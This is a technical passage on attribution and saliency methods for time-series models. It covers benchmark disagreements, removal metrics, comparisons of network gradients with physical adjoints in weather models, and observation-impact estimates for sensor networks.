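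Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their result covers attribution methods that satisfy completeness and, when a model is a sum of functions of single inputs, treat each function separately. Integrated gradients and Shapley values do both. For model classes as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no rule based only on such scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing at whether raising an input raises the output. The theorem concerns the worst case over all possible models, so the scores may be more reliable for a particular trained network, but they also found failures on eight standard datasets of tables and images. They recommend deciding on the question first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. They note that the gradient is reliable for very small changes and for linear models.

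For larger changes, some of the most direct evidence comes from research on language models. Researchers replace the value of one internal component with its value from another prompt and measure how the output changes. To save time, they often estimate this effect by multiplying the gradient by the change in the component's value. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared these estimates with measured effects and found that they shared only 27% of their variance. In the most extreme case, the output changed steeply at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope exaggerated the effect.

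*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of this error to curvature and corrects it with a second-order term. The correction works well for some sensor models too. For the heat meter f = ab at (3, 100), the gradient predicts that resetting both inputs to 2 lowers the output by 394. The second-order term changes the prediction to 296, the exact value. For the saturated alarm at x = 3, however, the term raises the predicted drop on resetting the reading to zero only from 0.004 to 0.028, while the true drop is 0.98. The curvature at x = 3 contains almost no information about the steep region around x = 1.

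Measuring the worst cases directly is more dependable. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components of GPT-2, an early language model, accounted for 80% of the error in the gradient estimates, so exact reruns on a few components removed much of it. If sensor models behave similarly, an engineer could compare gradient estimates with reruns on a few hundred past windows, find the sensors with the largest errors, and always rerun the model for those.

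Attributions are especially suspect for sensors that affect the output by two opposing routes, because a small error in estimating one route can exceed the net effect. *AtP* (2024) describes this failure in language models. If a reading raises a forecast by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.9 through another part of the network, the net effect is 0.1, but a 10% error in estimating the second route is 0.49.

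A gradient can therefore replace an intervention on the model if it passes the finite-step test at the size of the intended change, with all affected readings changed together. The derivative must also include every path from the reading to the output, including those through averages the software computes and forecasts fed back into the model. These conditions often hold for calibration drift and measurement noise, but often fail for a disconnected sensor or a switch to another operating mode. In those cases, rerunning the model once with the chosen replacement takes less computation than the gradient and gives the exact effect of that replacement on the model's output.

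## Benchmarks and why they disagree

An engineer who can rerun a model only a few hundred times needs attribution scores to decide which readings to change first. Researchers compare attribution methods for this use in two main ways. They either plant a feature at a known place in synthetic data and check whether the highest scores fall on it, or remove the highest-scoring readings and measure how much the model's output changes. These tests can rank the same methods in opposite orders, partly because the first compares the scores with the feature's location in the data and the second compares them with the model's behavior.

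### Why a model may ignore a planted feature

A planted-feature test scores a map by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of high-scoring readings that belong to the planted feature, and recall is the share of planted readings that score highly. If the planted feature covers 10 readings and the map highlights 8, including 6 of those 10, precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.6. Benchmarks usually average each figure over many cut-offs for a high score.

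*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) extended the team's earlier planted boxes to 70 synthetic datasets, each with 50 sensors and 50 time steps. Each box shifts the readings inside it up or down by 1, depending on the class. According to the paper's *Supplementary Material* (2020), a normal-sized box covers more than 35% of the window, or at least 875 readings.

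A classifier can be accurate using very few of the planted readings. Suppose the background is independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a model adds up n planted readings and checks the sign of the total. It misclassifies 16% of windows with one reading, 2.3% with four and 0.13% with nine. A model that used nine planted readings and ignored the other 866 would classify almost every window correctly, but a correct attribution map of that model would have a recall of about 1% when scored against all 875.

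A model can also use information that the answer key leaves out. *AnchorMoE* (2026) describes a synthetic dataset in which a short pattern identifies the class, but one channel also has a weak offset that depends on the class. The key marks only the pattern. If a classifier used the offset, an attribution map that correctly highlighted it would score lower on precision.

The remedy is to test the model before scoring the attribution map, by replacing the planted readings with background values, first all together and then in parts, and measuring how the output changes. If replacing half of the readings makes no difference, the benchmark shouldn't penalize the map for giving that half little attribution, unless the model can use the other half in its place.

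### The 2020 benchmark

Ismail and colleagues trained four kinds of network: an LSTM, their own LSTM variant that can look back over all earlier readings, a transformer, and a temporal convolutional network, which slides learned filters along the time axis. They applied ten attribution methods and a random control, and reported results only for models with more than 95% accuracy.

Ismail and colleagues found that no attribution method was clearly best. Precision and recall depended most on the choice of network, and many attribution maps were hardly better than random ones. The maps often identified the right time steps but gave high scores to almost every sensor at those times, including uninformative ones. When they trained an ordinary image network on the same sensor-by-time tables, treated as images, the maps picked out the right cells.

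Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, works on top of any attribution method:

1. Compute the usual map. Then set all sensors at one time step to zero, recompute the map, and add up the absolute changes in all its cells. This total is the score for that time step.
2. At each time step that scores above a threshold, set one sensor at a time to zero and add up the changes in the same way to get a score for the sensor.
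3. Multiply the two scores.

For the temporal convolutional network, rescaling raised the combined precision and recall score of plain gradients from 0.331 to 0.399 when the box stayed in the middle, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved. Even the improved maps were probably close to chance if the boxes were normal-sized, because a random map's precision equals the share of readings that are planted.

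Rescaling also changes what the scores mean, because they now measure how much removing a reading changes the map, not the output. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so rescaled gradients are zero for every reading, including the most important one. The method is also slow, needing up to 2,550 extra maps for 50 sensors and 50 time steps, although a faster version that scores times and sensors separately needs only 100.

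NeurIPS 2020 accepted the paper and published its reviews. One reviewer objected that six of the seven datasets were really images with one axis treated as time, so the confusion between times and sensors might come from the design of the data. The authors responded by generating data in which the informative sensors followed a nonlinear process with memory and the sign of their sum determined the class. They reported the same pattern. The reviewer raised the score from 3 to 4. The area chair remained unsure how relevant the new data were but liked the idea of the benchmark as a "unit test".

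The objection still applies to much of the published benchmark. In some of its backgrounds, each sensor's values depend on its earlier values, but the sensors are independent of one another and the planted signal is usually a constant. In a real plant, a valve's position at 14:00 changes the flow at 14:01, and a benchmark of independent sensors can't test how attribution maps handle that dependence. Failing such a simple test is a reason to doubt a method, but passing it is only weak evidence that the method will work on a real sensor network.

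### Opposite signs

In removal tests, cancellation between opposing readings can distort the comparison of two maps. Suppose a fault probability is

p = 0.5 + 0.3a − 0.3b + 0.05c + 0.05d

and all four readings are 1, so p is 0.6. One map ranks a and b first, which is correct, and another ranks c and d first. Replacing a and b with zero together leaves p at 0.6, while replacing c and d together lowers it to 0.5. The worse map wins. If the readings are removed one at a time and the sizes of the changes added up, the correct map gets 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and the other gets 0.1.

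Jang and colleagues turned this into a metric called cumulative prediction difference:

CPD = sum over k from 0 to K − 1 of |F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁)|

Here xₖ is the window after removing the k readings with the largest absolute scores, F is the list of class probabilities, and the bars mean the sum of absolute changes over all classes. With two classes, CPD is twice the sum of the absolute changes in the fault probability, so the two maps above get 1.2 and 0.2. A companion metric, cumulative prediction preservation, removes the readings with the smallest absolute scores first, and smaller values are better.

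Their test on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, shows how much the sign of an attribution score matters. They used integrated gradients to explain a recurrent network that predicted deaths in hospital. When they removed the top 10% of readings by absolute score, all at once, the network kept 97.4% of its original predictions. When they ranked the readings by signed score instead, so that those supporting the prediction were removed first, it kept only 85.5%, the largest effect of any method in that comparison. But the signed ranking lowered CPD from 0.342 to 0.248. The two metrics therefore favor different rankings of the same scores, as well as different attribution maps.

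The disagreement is larger for methods that learn a mask. Extrmask learns which readings to hide and what to replace them with, and ContraLSP learns a sparse mask using contrasting examples. This table compares them with integrated gradients, TIMING (the variant that keeps some segments at their recorded values) and Dynamask on MIMIC-III, with zero as the replacement value.

| Method | CPD, top 50 readings | Predictions kept, top 20% removed together | Average fall in predicted probability, top 20% removed together |
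|---|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.366 | 97.5% | 0.004 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.342 | 97.4% | 0.001 |
| Extrmask | 0.204 | 93.2% | 0.234 |
| Dynamask | 0.052 | 97.4% | 0.016 |
| ContraLSP | 0.013 | 92.1% | 0.127 |

Jang and colleagues conclude that earlier metrics underestimated integrated gradients, and the cancellation argument supports them. But cancellation doesn't make the last two columns wrong. For an engineer who wants a set of readings whose joint removal would overturn a prediction, Extrmask found much better sets here. With a convolutional network on the same task, removing the 20% of readings that ContraLSP ranked highest changed 42% of predictions, compared with 9.5% for integrated gradients.

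The columns also use different numbers of readings. A MIMIC-III window has 48 × 32 = 1,536 readings, so the top 20% is 307 readings rather than 50. A mask that gives hundreds of readings nearly the same weight may select a useful set without ranking its top 50 meaningfully.

### The same methods on planted data

Jang and colleagues also used Switch-Feature, a synthetic dataset with three sensors. A hidden state determines which sensor sets the probability of the label at each time step, and the answer key marks that sensor. ContraLSP had a recall of 0.851 against 0.433 for integrated gradients, while their precision was similar, at 0.970 and 0.918. On CPD, however, integrated gradients scored higher, at 0.196 against 0.158 for ContraLSP.

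Part of the recall gap may come from how the scores are distributed between 0 and 1. Averaging recall over cut-offs favours masks in which every selected reading has a weight near 1. A map that ranked all planted readings above all others, but spread the planted readings' scores evenly between 0 and 1, would have an average recall of only about 0.5.

The answer key for Switch-Feature is also incomplete. To know which sensor matters, a model has to work out the hidden state, which affects the average level of all three sensors. With the published settings, the label is 1 about 69% of the time in two of the states and about 27% of the time in the third, so identifying the state is most of the task. The sensors the key doesn't mark help with this. An attribution map that highlights only the marked readings would match the key perfectly but leave out some of what a good model uses.

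### Is cumulative prediction difference a fair test?

Integrated gradients has an advantage when removed readings are replaced with zero, because its baseline is also zero. It gives a score of zero to any reading that already equals zero, so it never uses one of its 50 removals on a reading that the replacement can't change. Hospital records have many gaps, which Jang and colleagues fill with a constant. If that constant is close to zero after preprocessing, the advantage could be large.

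One result suggests that the replacement value matters a lot. Occlusion scored only 0.016 on MIMIC-III, even though CPD is almost exactly the same procedure as replacing a reading with zero and measuring the change. The paper says that occlusion uses either zeros or uniform noise. If it used noise here, that could explain the low score, because replacing a reading that is already zero with noise can change the model's output.

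The match between integrated gradients' zero baseline and zero replacement doesn't explain the method's whole lead, because it stays ahead when removed readings are replaced with an average instead. With 10% of readings removed from MIMIC-III, the CPD of integrated gradients fell from 0.549 with zeros to 0.243 with averages, and Extrmask's fell from 0.305 to 0.154. Integrated gradients also stayed ahead of both Extrmask and ContraLSP on the other three datasets where the two replacements gave different results. On the remaining two datasets, every method's scores were identical under both replacements, probably because the series were already centred on zero, so those datasets provide no extra check. Using averages is only a partial check because an average is still a constant. A stronger test would use recorded values from similar windows.

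The other problem is that CPD counts movement back and forth, so it can depend on the order in which equally scored readings are removed. Suppose an alarm's log-odds are 0, so its probability is 0.5. Two readings each add 4 to the log-odds and two each subtract 4, so all four have the same absolute score. Removing them in alternating order, starting with a positive one, moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.018 and back, twice, for a total movement of 1.93. Removing both positive readings and then both negative ones takes the log-odds to −4, then −8, and back. The probability barely changes between −4 and −8, so the total is only 1.00.

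Jang and colleagues recognise this risk and say that users shouldn't alternate signs on purpose. But a ranking by absolute value can alternate signs unintentionally, while a mask of readings that all support the prediction saturates the output early. CPD then gives that mask a low score because its readings have a strong combined effect. The joint change and the cumulative change measure different things, and reporting both shows when they disagree.

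### When the two standards meet on the same data

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) applied both standards to the same maps in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* They planted one pulse, wave, trend or level shift in each noisy single-sensor series and varied its size or length between the two classes. If removal tests were a good substitute for checking maps against the feature's known location, maps that located the feature well should also have done well when the experimenters removed high-scoring readings.

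The correlation between the two scores ranged only from −0.18 to 0.29. Maps matched the planted feature better for the class with the larger or longer feature in seven of the eight datasets, but removal scores were better for the other class in six. For level shifts, the maps seemed to highlight mainly the edges, which may be all a model needs to detect a shift. The answer key marked the whole shift, so a map that highlighted the edges would score badly even if it described the model correctly.

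The replacement value can also resemble one of the classes. Baer, Grau and colleagues proposed this as an explanation for removal scores that differ between classes in an earlier paper, *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025). For example, an alarm model may classify a flat line as normal. Flattening the important readings then clears real alarms, but flattening readings in a normal window changes nothing, however good the map is. The average score would depend on how many alarms were in the test set. They suggest subtracting half the difference between the two classes' scores from the average as a penalty. A method that scores 1 on alarms and 0 on normal windows then gets 0 instead of 0.5, although reporting the two scores separately is more informative.

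Retraining avoids testing a model on inputs unlike its training data. *TimeSliver* (2026) keeps only the top-ranked time steps, sets the rest to zero in both the training and test data, and trains new models of four types. High accuracy means that those time steps contain enough information to identify the class, but not that the original model used them. This test is therefore better for choosing which data to record than for explaining an alarm.

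Even metrics with similar purposes differ in detail. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compares two removal metrics. One ignores readings with zero or negative scores and draws replacements from a chosen distribution. The other ranks readings by absolute score and takes replacements from a series of the opposite class. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* calls such decisions "protocol judgment calls". *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026) finds little overlap between the metrics in three common libraries. In *xaitimesynth*, Baer (2026) offers a shared package for building data with planted features, because each study had been building its own from scratch.

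### Which conclusions survive?

Integrated gradients remains fairly useful for finding influential readings. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested it on newer hospital records, with three prediction tasks and three networks. They removed readings together, so cancellation could have hurt it, but it still beat both random scores and LIME, which fits a simple model around each input, in all nine combinations of task and network. It beat an approximation of Shapley values in seven. A method that weights a network's attention by its gradients did better than integrated gradients in four of the six combinations where it could run, and was about 15 times faster. Fan and colleagues didn't test learned masks, so their results can't settle the dispute over Extrmask and ContraLSP.

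The advantage of integrated gradients over plain gradients is less certain. Mercier and colleagues started with a series of zeros and restored the highest-scoring readings until 90% of the model's predictions matched the originals. Integrated gradients needed fewer readings than plain gradients on four of six datasets and more on one. On pen movements, for instance, it needed 12% of the readings, while plain gradients needed 34%. Starting from zeros also suits integrated gradients, which usually uses zeros as its baseline. In the planted-feature tests by Baer and colleagues, the published scores average about 0.30 for plain gradients, 0.28 for integrated gradients and 0.22 for occlusion, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The choice between plain and integrated gradients therefore matters most when the question is about removing readings or when the model saturates.

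Learned masks don't have a general advantage on planted features either. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) reports a combined precision and recall score of 0.75 for integrated gradients on one synthetic dataset, against 0.22 for Dynamask. It also finds integrated gradients ahead on another synthetic dataset and on heart recordings. ContraLSP's result on Switch-Feature is evidence only about that method and dataset.

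TIMING beat ordinary integrated gradients on CPD with both replacement values, but most of the margins were small. With average replacement, it scored 0.250 against 0.243 on MIMIC-III and 0.463 against 0.448 on activity recordings. The margin was much larger on simulated boiler faults, at 1.259 against 0.759. These results come from the paper that introduced both TIMING and CPD, so the comparison would be worth repeating on one's own model before adopting TIMING.

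The most consistent finding is that the network matters as much as the attribution method. In tests by Baer and colleagues that used the same planted features, integrated gradients averaged about 0.18 on one architecture and 0.37 on another. Fan and colleagues found that DeepLIFT, a faster relative of integrated gradients, did worse than random scores in three of nine combinations, all with networks that used attention. A published benchmark's ranking of methods may therefore not hold for a different model.

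A local benchmark is more useful for a model already in service. Engineers can build one from a few hundred recorded windows, including both alarms and normal operation, and replace removed readings with values from normal windows at the same load and hour. For each candidate map, they can remove the same number of readings, first one at a time and then all together, and compare the results with those of a random map. The joint result is the better basis for choosing a map if they want to find which sensors could fail together without silencing the alarm. If they want to find every reading with a strong influence in either direction, the cumulative result from removing readings one at a time deserves more weight.

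## Comparing gradients with known physics

A benchmark run on one's own model can show whether a saliency map describes that model, but not whether the model responds to its inputs as the real process would. Checking this requires the derivatives of the process itself, which scientists can get for a few systems by differentiating the governing equations. Weather forecasters have done this for decades, so their field has the best evidence on how saliency maps compare with physics.

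### The adjoint of a physical model

A physical weather model advances the state of the atmosphere in short time steps. Each step has a table of partial derivatives, the Jacobian, which shows how a small change in each variable before the step alters each variable after it. The tangent linear model multiplies a small change by these tables in time order to approximate its effect on the forecast. Chrust, in the training lecture *TL & AD Models for 4D-Var*, says this takes about 1.5 times as much computation as the weather model. However, each run follows only one pattern of changes, so testing a million initial values separately would take a million runs.

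The adjoint model starts from one forecast number, such as the average wind energy over a bay 36 hours ahead, and works backwards, multiplying by the transposed tables of derivatives from the last step to the first. One pass gives the derivative of that number with respect to every initial value. *What Is an Adjoint Model?* (Errico, 1997) describes sensitivity analysis as the adjoint's main application, from which all the others derive.

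Backpropagation performs the same multiplications in the same order as the adjoint method, so a saliency map is the adjoint sensitivity of a learned model. It differs from the adjoint sensitivity of a physical model because the function being differentiated is whatever the network learned rather than the equations of physics.

The three Lorenz equations give a small example:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

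dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Over a time step of 0.01, y changes by about 0.01 × [x(28 − z) − y]. At x = 1, y = 2 and z = 20, the slopes of the new y are 0.08 with respect to x, 0.99 with respect to y and −0.01 with respect to z. An adjoint calculation for y starts with these three slopes and carries them back through the earlier steps.

### Three references from the Lorenz equations

Higgs and colleagues trained their network to forecast this system 0.25 time units ahead, which takes 25 such steps. The network has three hidden layers, and its R² on held-out data was 0.9999, so it left only about 0.01% of the variance unexplained. They then built three references from the equations, without using the network:

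- the plain derivative of the physical forecast, to compare with saliency;
- that derivative multiplied by the state, to compare with gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation;
- the derivative averaged along a path from the mean state and multiplied by the distance moved, to compare with integrated gradients and Shapley values.

Each reference is an attribution method's formula evaluated with the physical derivative, so a contribution map isn't scored lower for not being a sensitivity map.

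For every method except the α1β0 rule for relevance propagation, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference across 500 states. With a mismatched reference, the correlation fell to 0.19 to 0.33. The signs, a coarser test, agreed 90% to 100% of the time with matching references and 65% to 76% of the time with mismatched ones.

The signed sensitivities have near-zero correlation with the gradient-times-input scores. The two matching references are also almost uncorrelated, so the network is not the cause. Much of the disagreement comes from a symmetry of the Lorenz system, in which every state (x, y, z) has a mirror image (−x, −y, z) with slopes of the same size. Multiplying by x keeps the sign of a slope on one side and reverses it on the other, so the two sides cancel in the correlation. The two scores could agree much better for sensors whose readings are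 always positive, such as flow meters in their raw units.

The results also varied by region. The Lorenz system spends most of its time circling within one of two lobes, where small disturbances grow little, and sometimes crosses a corridor between them, where they grow quickly. Higgs and colleagues measured how unevenly the equations stretch small disturbances in different directions, which is most extreme in the corridor. As this unevenness rose, disagreement with the matching reference fell for six of the seven methods (rank correlations of −0.46 to −0.80), and forecast error rose (0.23). Agreement with the physics therefore tended to be worst in the stable lobes, where the network forecast best, although the link with forecast error is weak.

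The overall correlations can be high despite poor agreement in the lobes because they depend mostly on large slopes, which occur mostly in the corridor. The regional comparison uses the angle between the learned and physical slopes at each state, so small slopes count as much as large ones. Suppose the true slopes for two inputs are 5 and 0 and the network has learned 5 and 0.1. On a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle, the disagreement is 0.0002. If the true slopes are 0.2 and 0 and the network has learned 0.2 and 0.1, the same error of 0.1 gives a disagreement of 0.11. A map in the lobes is therefore more likely to rank the inputs wrongly, even though the errors in the slopes may be no larger there.

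### Why low forecast error does not fix the slopes

Like the wobbly function, a network can have a small forecast error and a large slope error, because training usually penalises only the first. How much the slope error matters depends on the true slope. Suppose a network's error drifts from 0.01 to −0.01 as one input rises by 0.05. The forecast is never off by more than 0.01, but its slope is too low by 0.4. This hardly matters if the true slope is 5, but if it is 0.2, the learned slope is −0.2 and the map shows the wrong direction. Higgs and colleagues similarly argue that in the lobes, where errors do not grow, many incorrect sets of slopes can still produce good forecasts.

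The training data also don't cover every direction in which a state could change. Lorenz states settle very close to a thin, folded surface, so the data contain almost no examples of what happens to a state moved off it. The network's slope in that direction depends largely on its design and on chance in training.

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, tested this on a larger system. They simulated a fluid heated from below and cooled from above, and trained four networks on the same 50 simulations. On 20 new simulations, all four networks kept their average forecast error below about 12% for 100 steps. Chen and colleagues then differentiated each network's forecast of the mean temperature of a small region 20 steps ahead, and compared the gradients with those from an adjoint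 of the simulation. The table lists the networks from most to least accurate forecaster.

| Network | Relative error of the sensitivities | Cosine similarity to the adjoint |
|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | about 2 | 0.3 |
| AFNO | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| FNO | about 2 | 0.3 |

A blank map would have a relative error of 1, and three of the four networks did worse than that. Rescaling the maps would not make them accurate, because a map with a cosine similarity of 0.3 has a relative error of about 0.95 even at the best scale. The second-best forecaster matched the physics no better than the worst one.

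Chen and colleagues also changed the initial states by finite amounts and ran the networks again. Each network's gradients predicted its own responses well, but those responses differed from the simulation's. The maps therefore described the networks accurately but not how the fluid responds to a disturbance. All four maps would have passed a test that compared them only with the networks' own responses to finite changes.

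The adjoint comparison covers only one idealised flow, so it does not show how common the problem is. Chen and colleagues suggest that some network designs preserve local pathways better than others, but they call this a hypothesis because the networks differ in other ways too.

### Do AI weather models have realistic gradients?

One of the most encouraging results concerns Xynthia, a storm that hit Europe in February 2010. In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) took a 36-hour forecast from an AI model, SFNO, and differentiated the average kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay with respect to the initial weather. They compared the result with an earlier study that used the adjoint of a physical model, COAMPS.

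Both models were most sensitive to moisture in a narrow filament west of the Azores, inside a long band of moist air that fed the storm. Their sensitivity patterns for temperature and north-south wind were also very similar. When Baño-Medina and colleagues changed the initial state along the gradient, by amounts comparable to the uncertainty in weather analyses, the wind energy rose by up to 70 m²/s² in a forecast where it exceeded 200 m²/s². Reversing the changes lowered it by about as much. The same changes had almost no effect when moved 20 degrees west.

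There were also discrepancies. SFNO showed a sensitivity high in the atmosphere that has no known physical explanation. It also depended heavily on geopotential, a measure of the height of pressure surfaces, which COAMPS does not step forward in time. Changing the initial state altered surface pressure less in SFNO than in the physical model. Baño-Medina and colleagues describe the comparison as purely qualitative because the two models used different starting data, variables and grids.

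They also say that backpropagation, unlike an adjoint, does not assume that small disturbances grow linearly. But both methods give a first-order derivative along one forecast. In Xynthia's case, the evidence that that derivative holds for realistic changes is that the response was nearly symmetric in the two directions.

Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, reached a less favourable conclusion about GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model. They first checked their derivatives. If M is the tangent linear model and Mᵀ its adjoint, then (Mu)·v and u·(Mᵀv) must be equal for any two lists of numbers u and v. In their test, the two products agreed to 15 digits. They also compared the tangent linear model with the effect of small finite changes. These checks make a programming error an unlikely explanation for their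 findings.

One test compared GraphCast with a physical model, MPAS-A, by measuring what their six-hour temperature forecasts for a point in the core of a jet stream were sensitive to. Wind at 50 metres per second carries air more than 1,000 kilometres in that time, so the forecast should be sensitive mostly to conditions upwind, as it was in MPAS-A. GraphCast's forecast was sensitive to temperature only at the point itself. Its sensitivity to wind extended upwind, with some noise, but its sensitivity to humidity was about ten times that of MPAS-A.

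The signal at the point itself probably appears because GraphCast forecasts by adding a predicted change to the current state. A change at one grid point therefore carries over into the forecast unless the network learns to cancel it, and real weather almost never changes at one point alone. NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations for large-scale flow with learned components for processes such as clouds, had more realistic upwind patterns but also noise at several heights.

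Some of the humidity discrepancy may come from the reference, the adjoint of MPAS-A, which omits convection and radiation. GraphCast's gradient includes whatever the network learned about them. Physical models that include such processes can also be imperfect references. *WRF-JAX v1.1.28* (2026), which describes a differentiable regional weather model, notes that threshold tests and lookup tables make some of the model's gradients approximate. A mismatch between a network's gradient and an adjoint is therefore a reason to investigate both models.

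A larger comparison, *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity* (Doyle and Lloveras, 2026), supports the optimistic view. It reports correlations of 0.7 or more between AI and physical sensitivities in over 100 cases, for forecasts of about 48 hours. At a correlation of 0.7, the two maps share about half their variance, which is enough to find the main sensitive regions but not to trust every cell. The result is compatible with the faults Tian and colleagues found, because a target that covers a region, such as the Bay of Biscay, averages out much of the noise seen with a single-point target. Engineers can therefore trust a map for a plant's mean temperature more than one for a single thermometer.

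Doyle and Lloveras consider GraphCast's gradients consistent with atmospheric dynamics beyond ten days, where no physical adjoint is available to check them. For a five-day forecast of Storm Pedro in February 2026, they repeatedly adjusted the initial state along the gradient until the forecast improved. Repeating the adjustment accounts for curvature, but the changes may compensate for faults in GraphCast as well as for errors in the initial weather data.

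### Checks without an adjoint

Most industrial sensor networks have no adjoint. Chen and colleagues also had none to compare with when they studied a model that forecasts El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, and they used three other checks. They kept only sensitivities that were statistically significant across 11 El Niño events, confirmed that the gradients predicted the effect of finite changes to the inputs, and compared the patterns with known mechanisms. For example, the forecast depended on westerly winds over the tropical Pacific, which help move warm water east.

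Only the third check concerns the real ocean. It can show that a model is implausible, but it can't confirm a dependence that nobody has explained yet. A plant engineer can check a model the same way, using known signs and delays. More coolant flow should lower a predicted temperature, and a change at an upstream flow meter should matter only once the water has had time to arrive. If the water takes ten minutes to arrive and the model's five-minute forecast responds strongly to the upstream meter, the model is probably using the meter as a proxy for something else.

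### Which observations improve a forecast?

Agencies that fund large weather sensor networks want to know which instruments are worth their cost. The gradient of a forecast with respect to each observation, called forecast sensitivity to observations, shows how the forecast would change if that observation changed slightly, but not whether the observation improved the forecast.

One step towards that is to differentiate the forecast error. *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models* (2025) did this for Hurricane Ian and inferred that a slightly more southerly jet stream in the initial conditions would have improved the forecast. Forecast sensitivity-based observation impact (FSOI) goes further and divides the change in error among the observations used. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) applied FSOI to GraphDOP, an AI model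 that forecasts directly from satellite and station measurements.

Let yᵢ be an observation, bᵢ the value that the model had forecast for it from the previous 12 hours of data, and e the squared error of the next forecast. Then

impact of observation i = (yᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂e/∂xᵢ at b and at y

where xᵢ is the model's input for that observation. A negative impact means that the observation reduced the error. This is integrated gradients with only the two ends of the path, using the model's own expectation as the baseline and forecast error as the output. The impacts add up exactly to the change in error if the forecast is linear in the observations, and approximately otherwise. Conventional weather models first blend observations into an estimate of the atmosphere, so for them the calculation must also go back through the blending.

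Suppose a model forecasts temperature as the mean of two stations' readings. Both stations were expected to read 10°C, but they read 14°C and 9°C, so the forecast rises from 10°C to 11.5°C. The true temperature is 12°C, so the squared error falls from 4 to 0.25, a change of −3.75. The slope of the squared error with respect to each station is −2 at the expected readings and −0.5 at the actual ones, an average of −1.25. Multiplying each station's departure from its expected reading by this average gives an impact of 4 × −1.25 = −5 for the first station and −1 × −1.25 = 1.25 for the second.

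The second station seems to have done harm by lowering a forecast that needed to rise, but its thermometer may be accurate. Laloyaux and colleagues saw this happen systematically over northern Canada, where GraphDOP has a cold bias of a few tenths of a degree. Observations colder than the model predicted reinforced that bias and were more likely to increase the error. Both the sensor and the model therefore need a calibration check before anyone replaces a sensor because of a harmful score.

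In a reduced version of GraphDOP, most kinds of observation lowered the 12-hour error in January and February 2023. Two microwave channels, one sensitive to the surface and one to humidity, were among the most helpful. Two others increased the error, perhaps because they mix signals from the surface and the atmosphere.

The ranking also depended on the forecast's lead time. In one-day forecasts of temperatures at weather-balloon stations around Antarctica, balloon temperatures contributed about 3% of the impact and one infrared satellite channel about 2%. In four-day forecasts, the balloon temperatures contributed 0.5% and the satellite channel 3%. Laloyaux and colleagues suggest that longer forecasts need information about the broader weather pattern, which satellites observe better in that region.

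### Impact estimates and withheld observations

The older way to assess an instrument's value is an observing system experiment. Forecasters run the whole system without the instrument's data for a long period and compare the forecasts with those made using all the data. This measures what the forecasts would lose without the instrument, whereas FSOI measures how much each observation contributed while all the others were present.

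The two methods can rank sensors in opposite orders, as in this small network. Region A has two identical sensors, each with an error variance of 1. Region B has one sensor with an error variance of 3. Before any observations, the estimate for each region has an error variance of 1. The best weighted average of this estimate and the observations reduces the variance to 1/3 in region A and 3/4 in region B. The table shows the average reduction in squared error that each method credits to one sensor.

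| Measure | One of the twins in A | The only sensor in B |
|---|---|---|
| Impact estimate (FSOI) | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Loss when it is withheld, other weights unchanged | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Loss when it is withheld, other weights readjusted | 0.17 | 0.25 |

FSOI divides region A's improvement of 2/3 equally between the twins, so each ranks above the sensor in B. Withholding one twin reduces the improvement by less than its share because the other still covers the region, and by even less if the system then gives the remaining twin more weight. A conventional weather system makes this adjustment automatically. For a trained network, the middle row corresponds to replacing the missing reading with its expected value, and the last row to retraining without the sensor.

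Several other differences can change a ranking:

- **Time.** A withheld instrument is missing from every earlier forecast cycle too, so its loss can build up. FSOI starts from an expected value that already benefits from the instrument's past data.
- **Target.** FSOI explains one chosen error measure at one lead time. The forecasts from a withholding experiment can be scored on many measures and lead times.
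- **Size of the change.** FSOI relies on gradients at two points, while withholding data measures the full response of the system, including thresholds and saturation.
- **Counting.** Laloyaux and colleagues report the mean impact per observation, but an experiment usually removes a whole instrument. If 1,000 buoy readings have an impact of 0.01 each and 100,000 satellite readings have 0.001 each, the buoys rank first per reading and the satellite ranks first in total, by 100 to 10.

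Laloyaux and colleagues propose training or running GraphDOP without the observations that consistently increase its error, but had not yet tried either when they wrote the paper. Until someone does, the impact scores are evidence of how the observations affected these forecasts, but not of how good the forecasts would be without them.

For a plant with 50 sensors, FSOI needs two gradient computations per window and scores every sensor at once. Retraining without each sensor would take 50 training runs and still miss pairs that can replace each other. A sensible compromise is to use FSOI scores from several months to list candidates for removal, add to the list any groups of sensors that measure nearly the same thing, and retrain only without the sensors or groups listed. The decision to switch off a sensor should rest on the retrained models' errors, including their errors on the rare faults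 the sensor is there to catch.

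## Correlated sensors: what the model uses and what the data support

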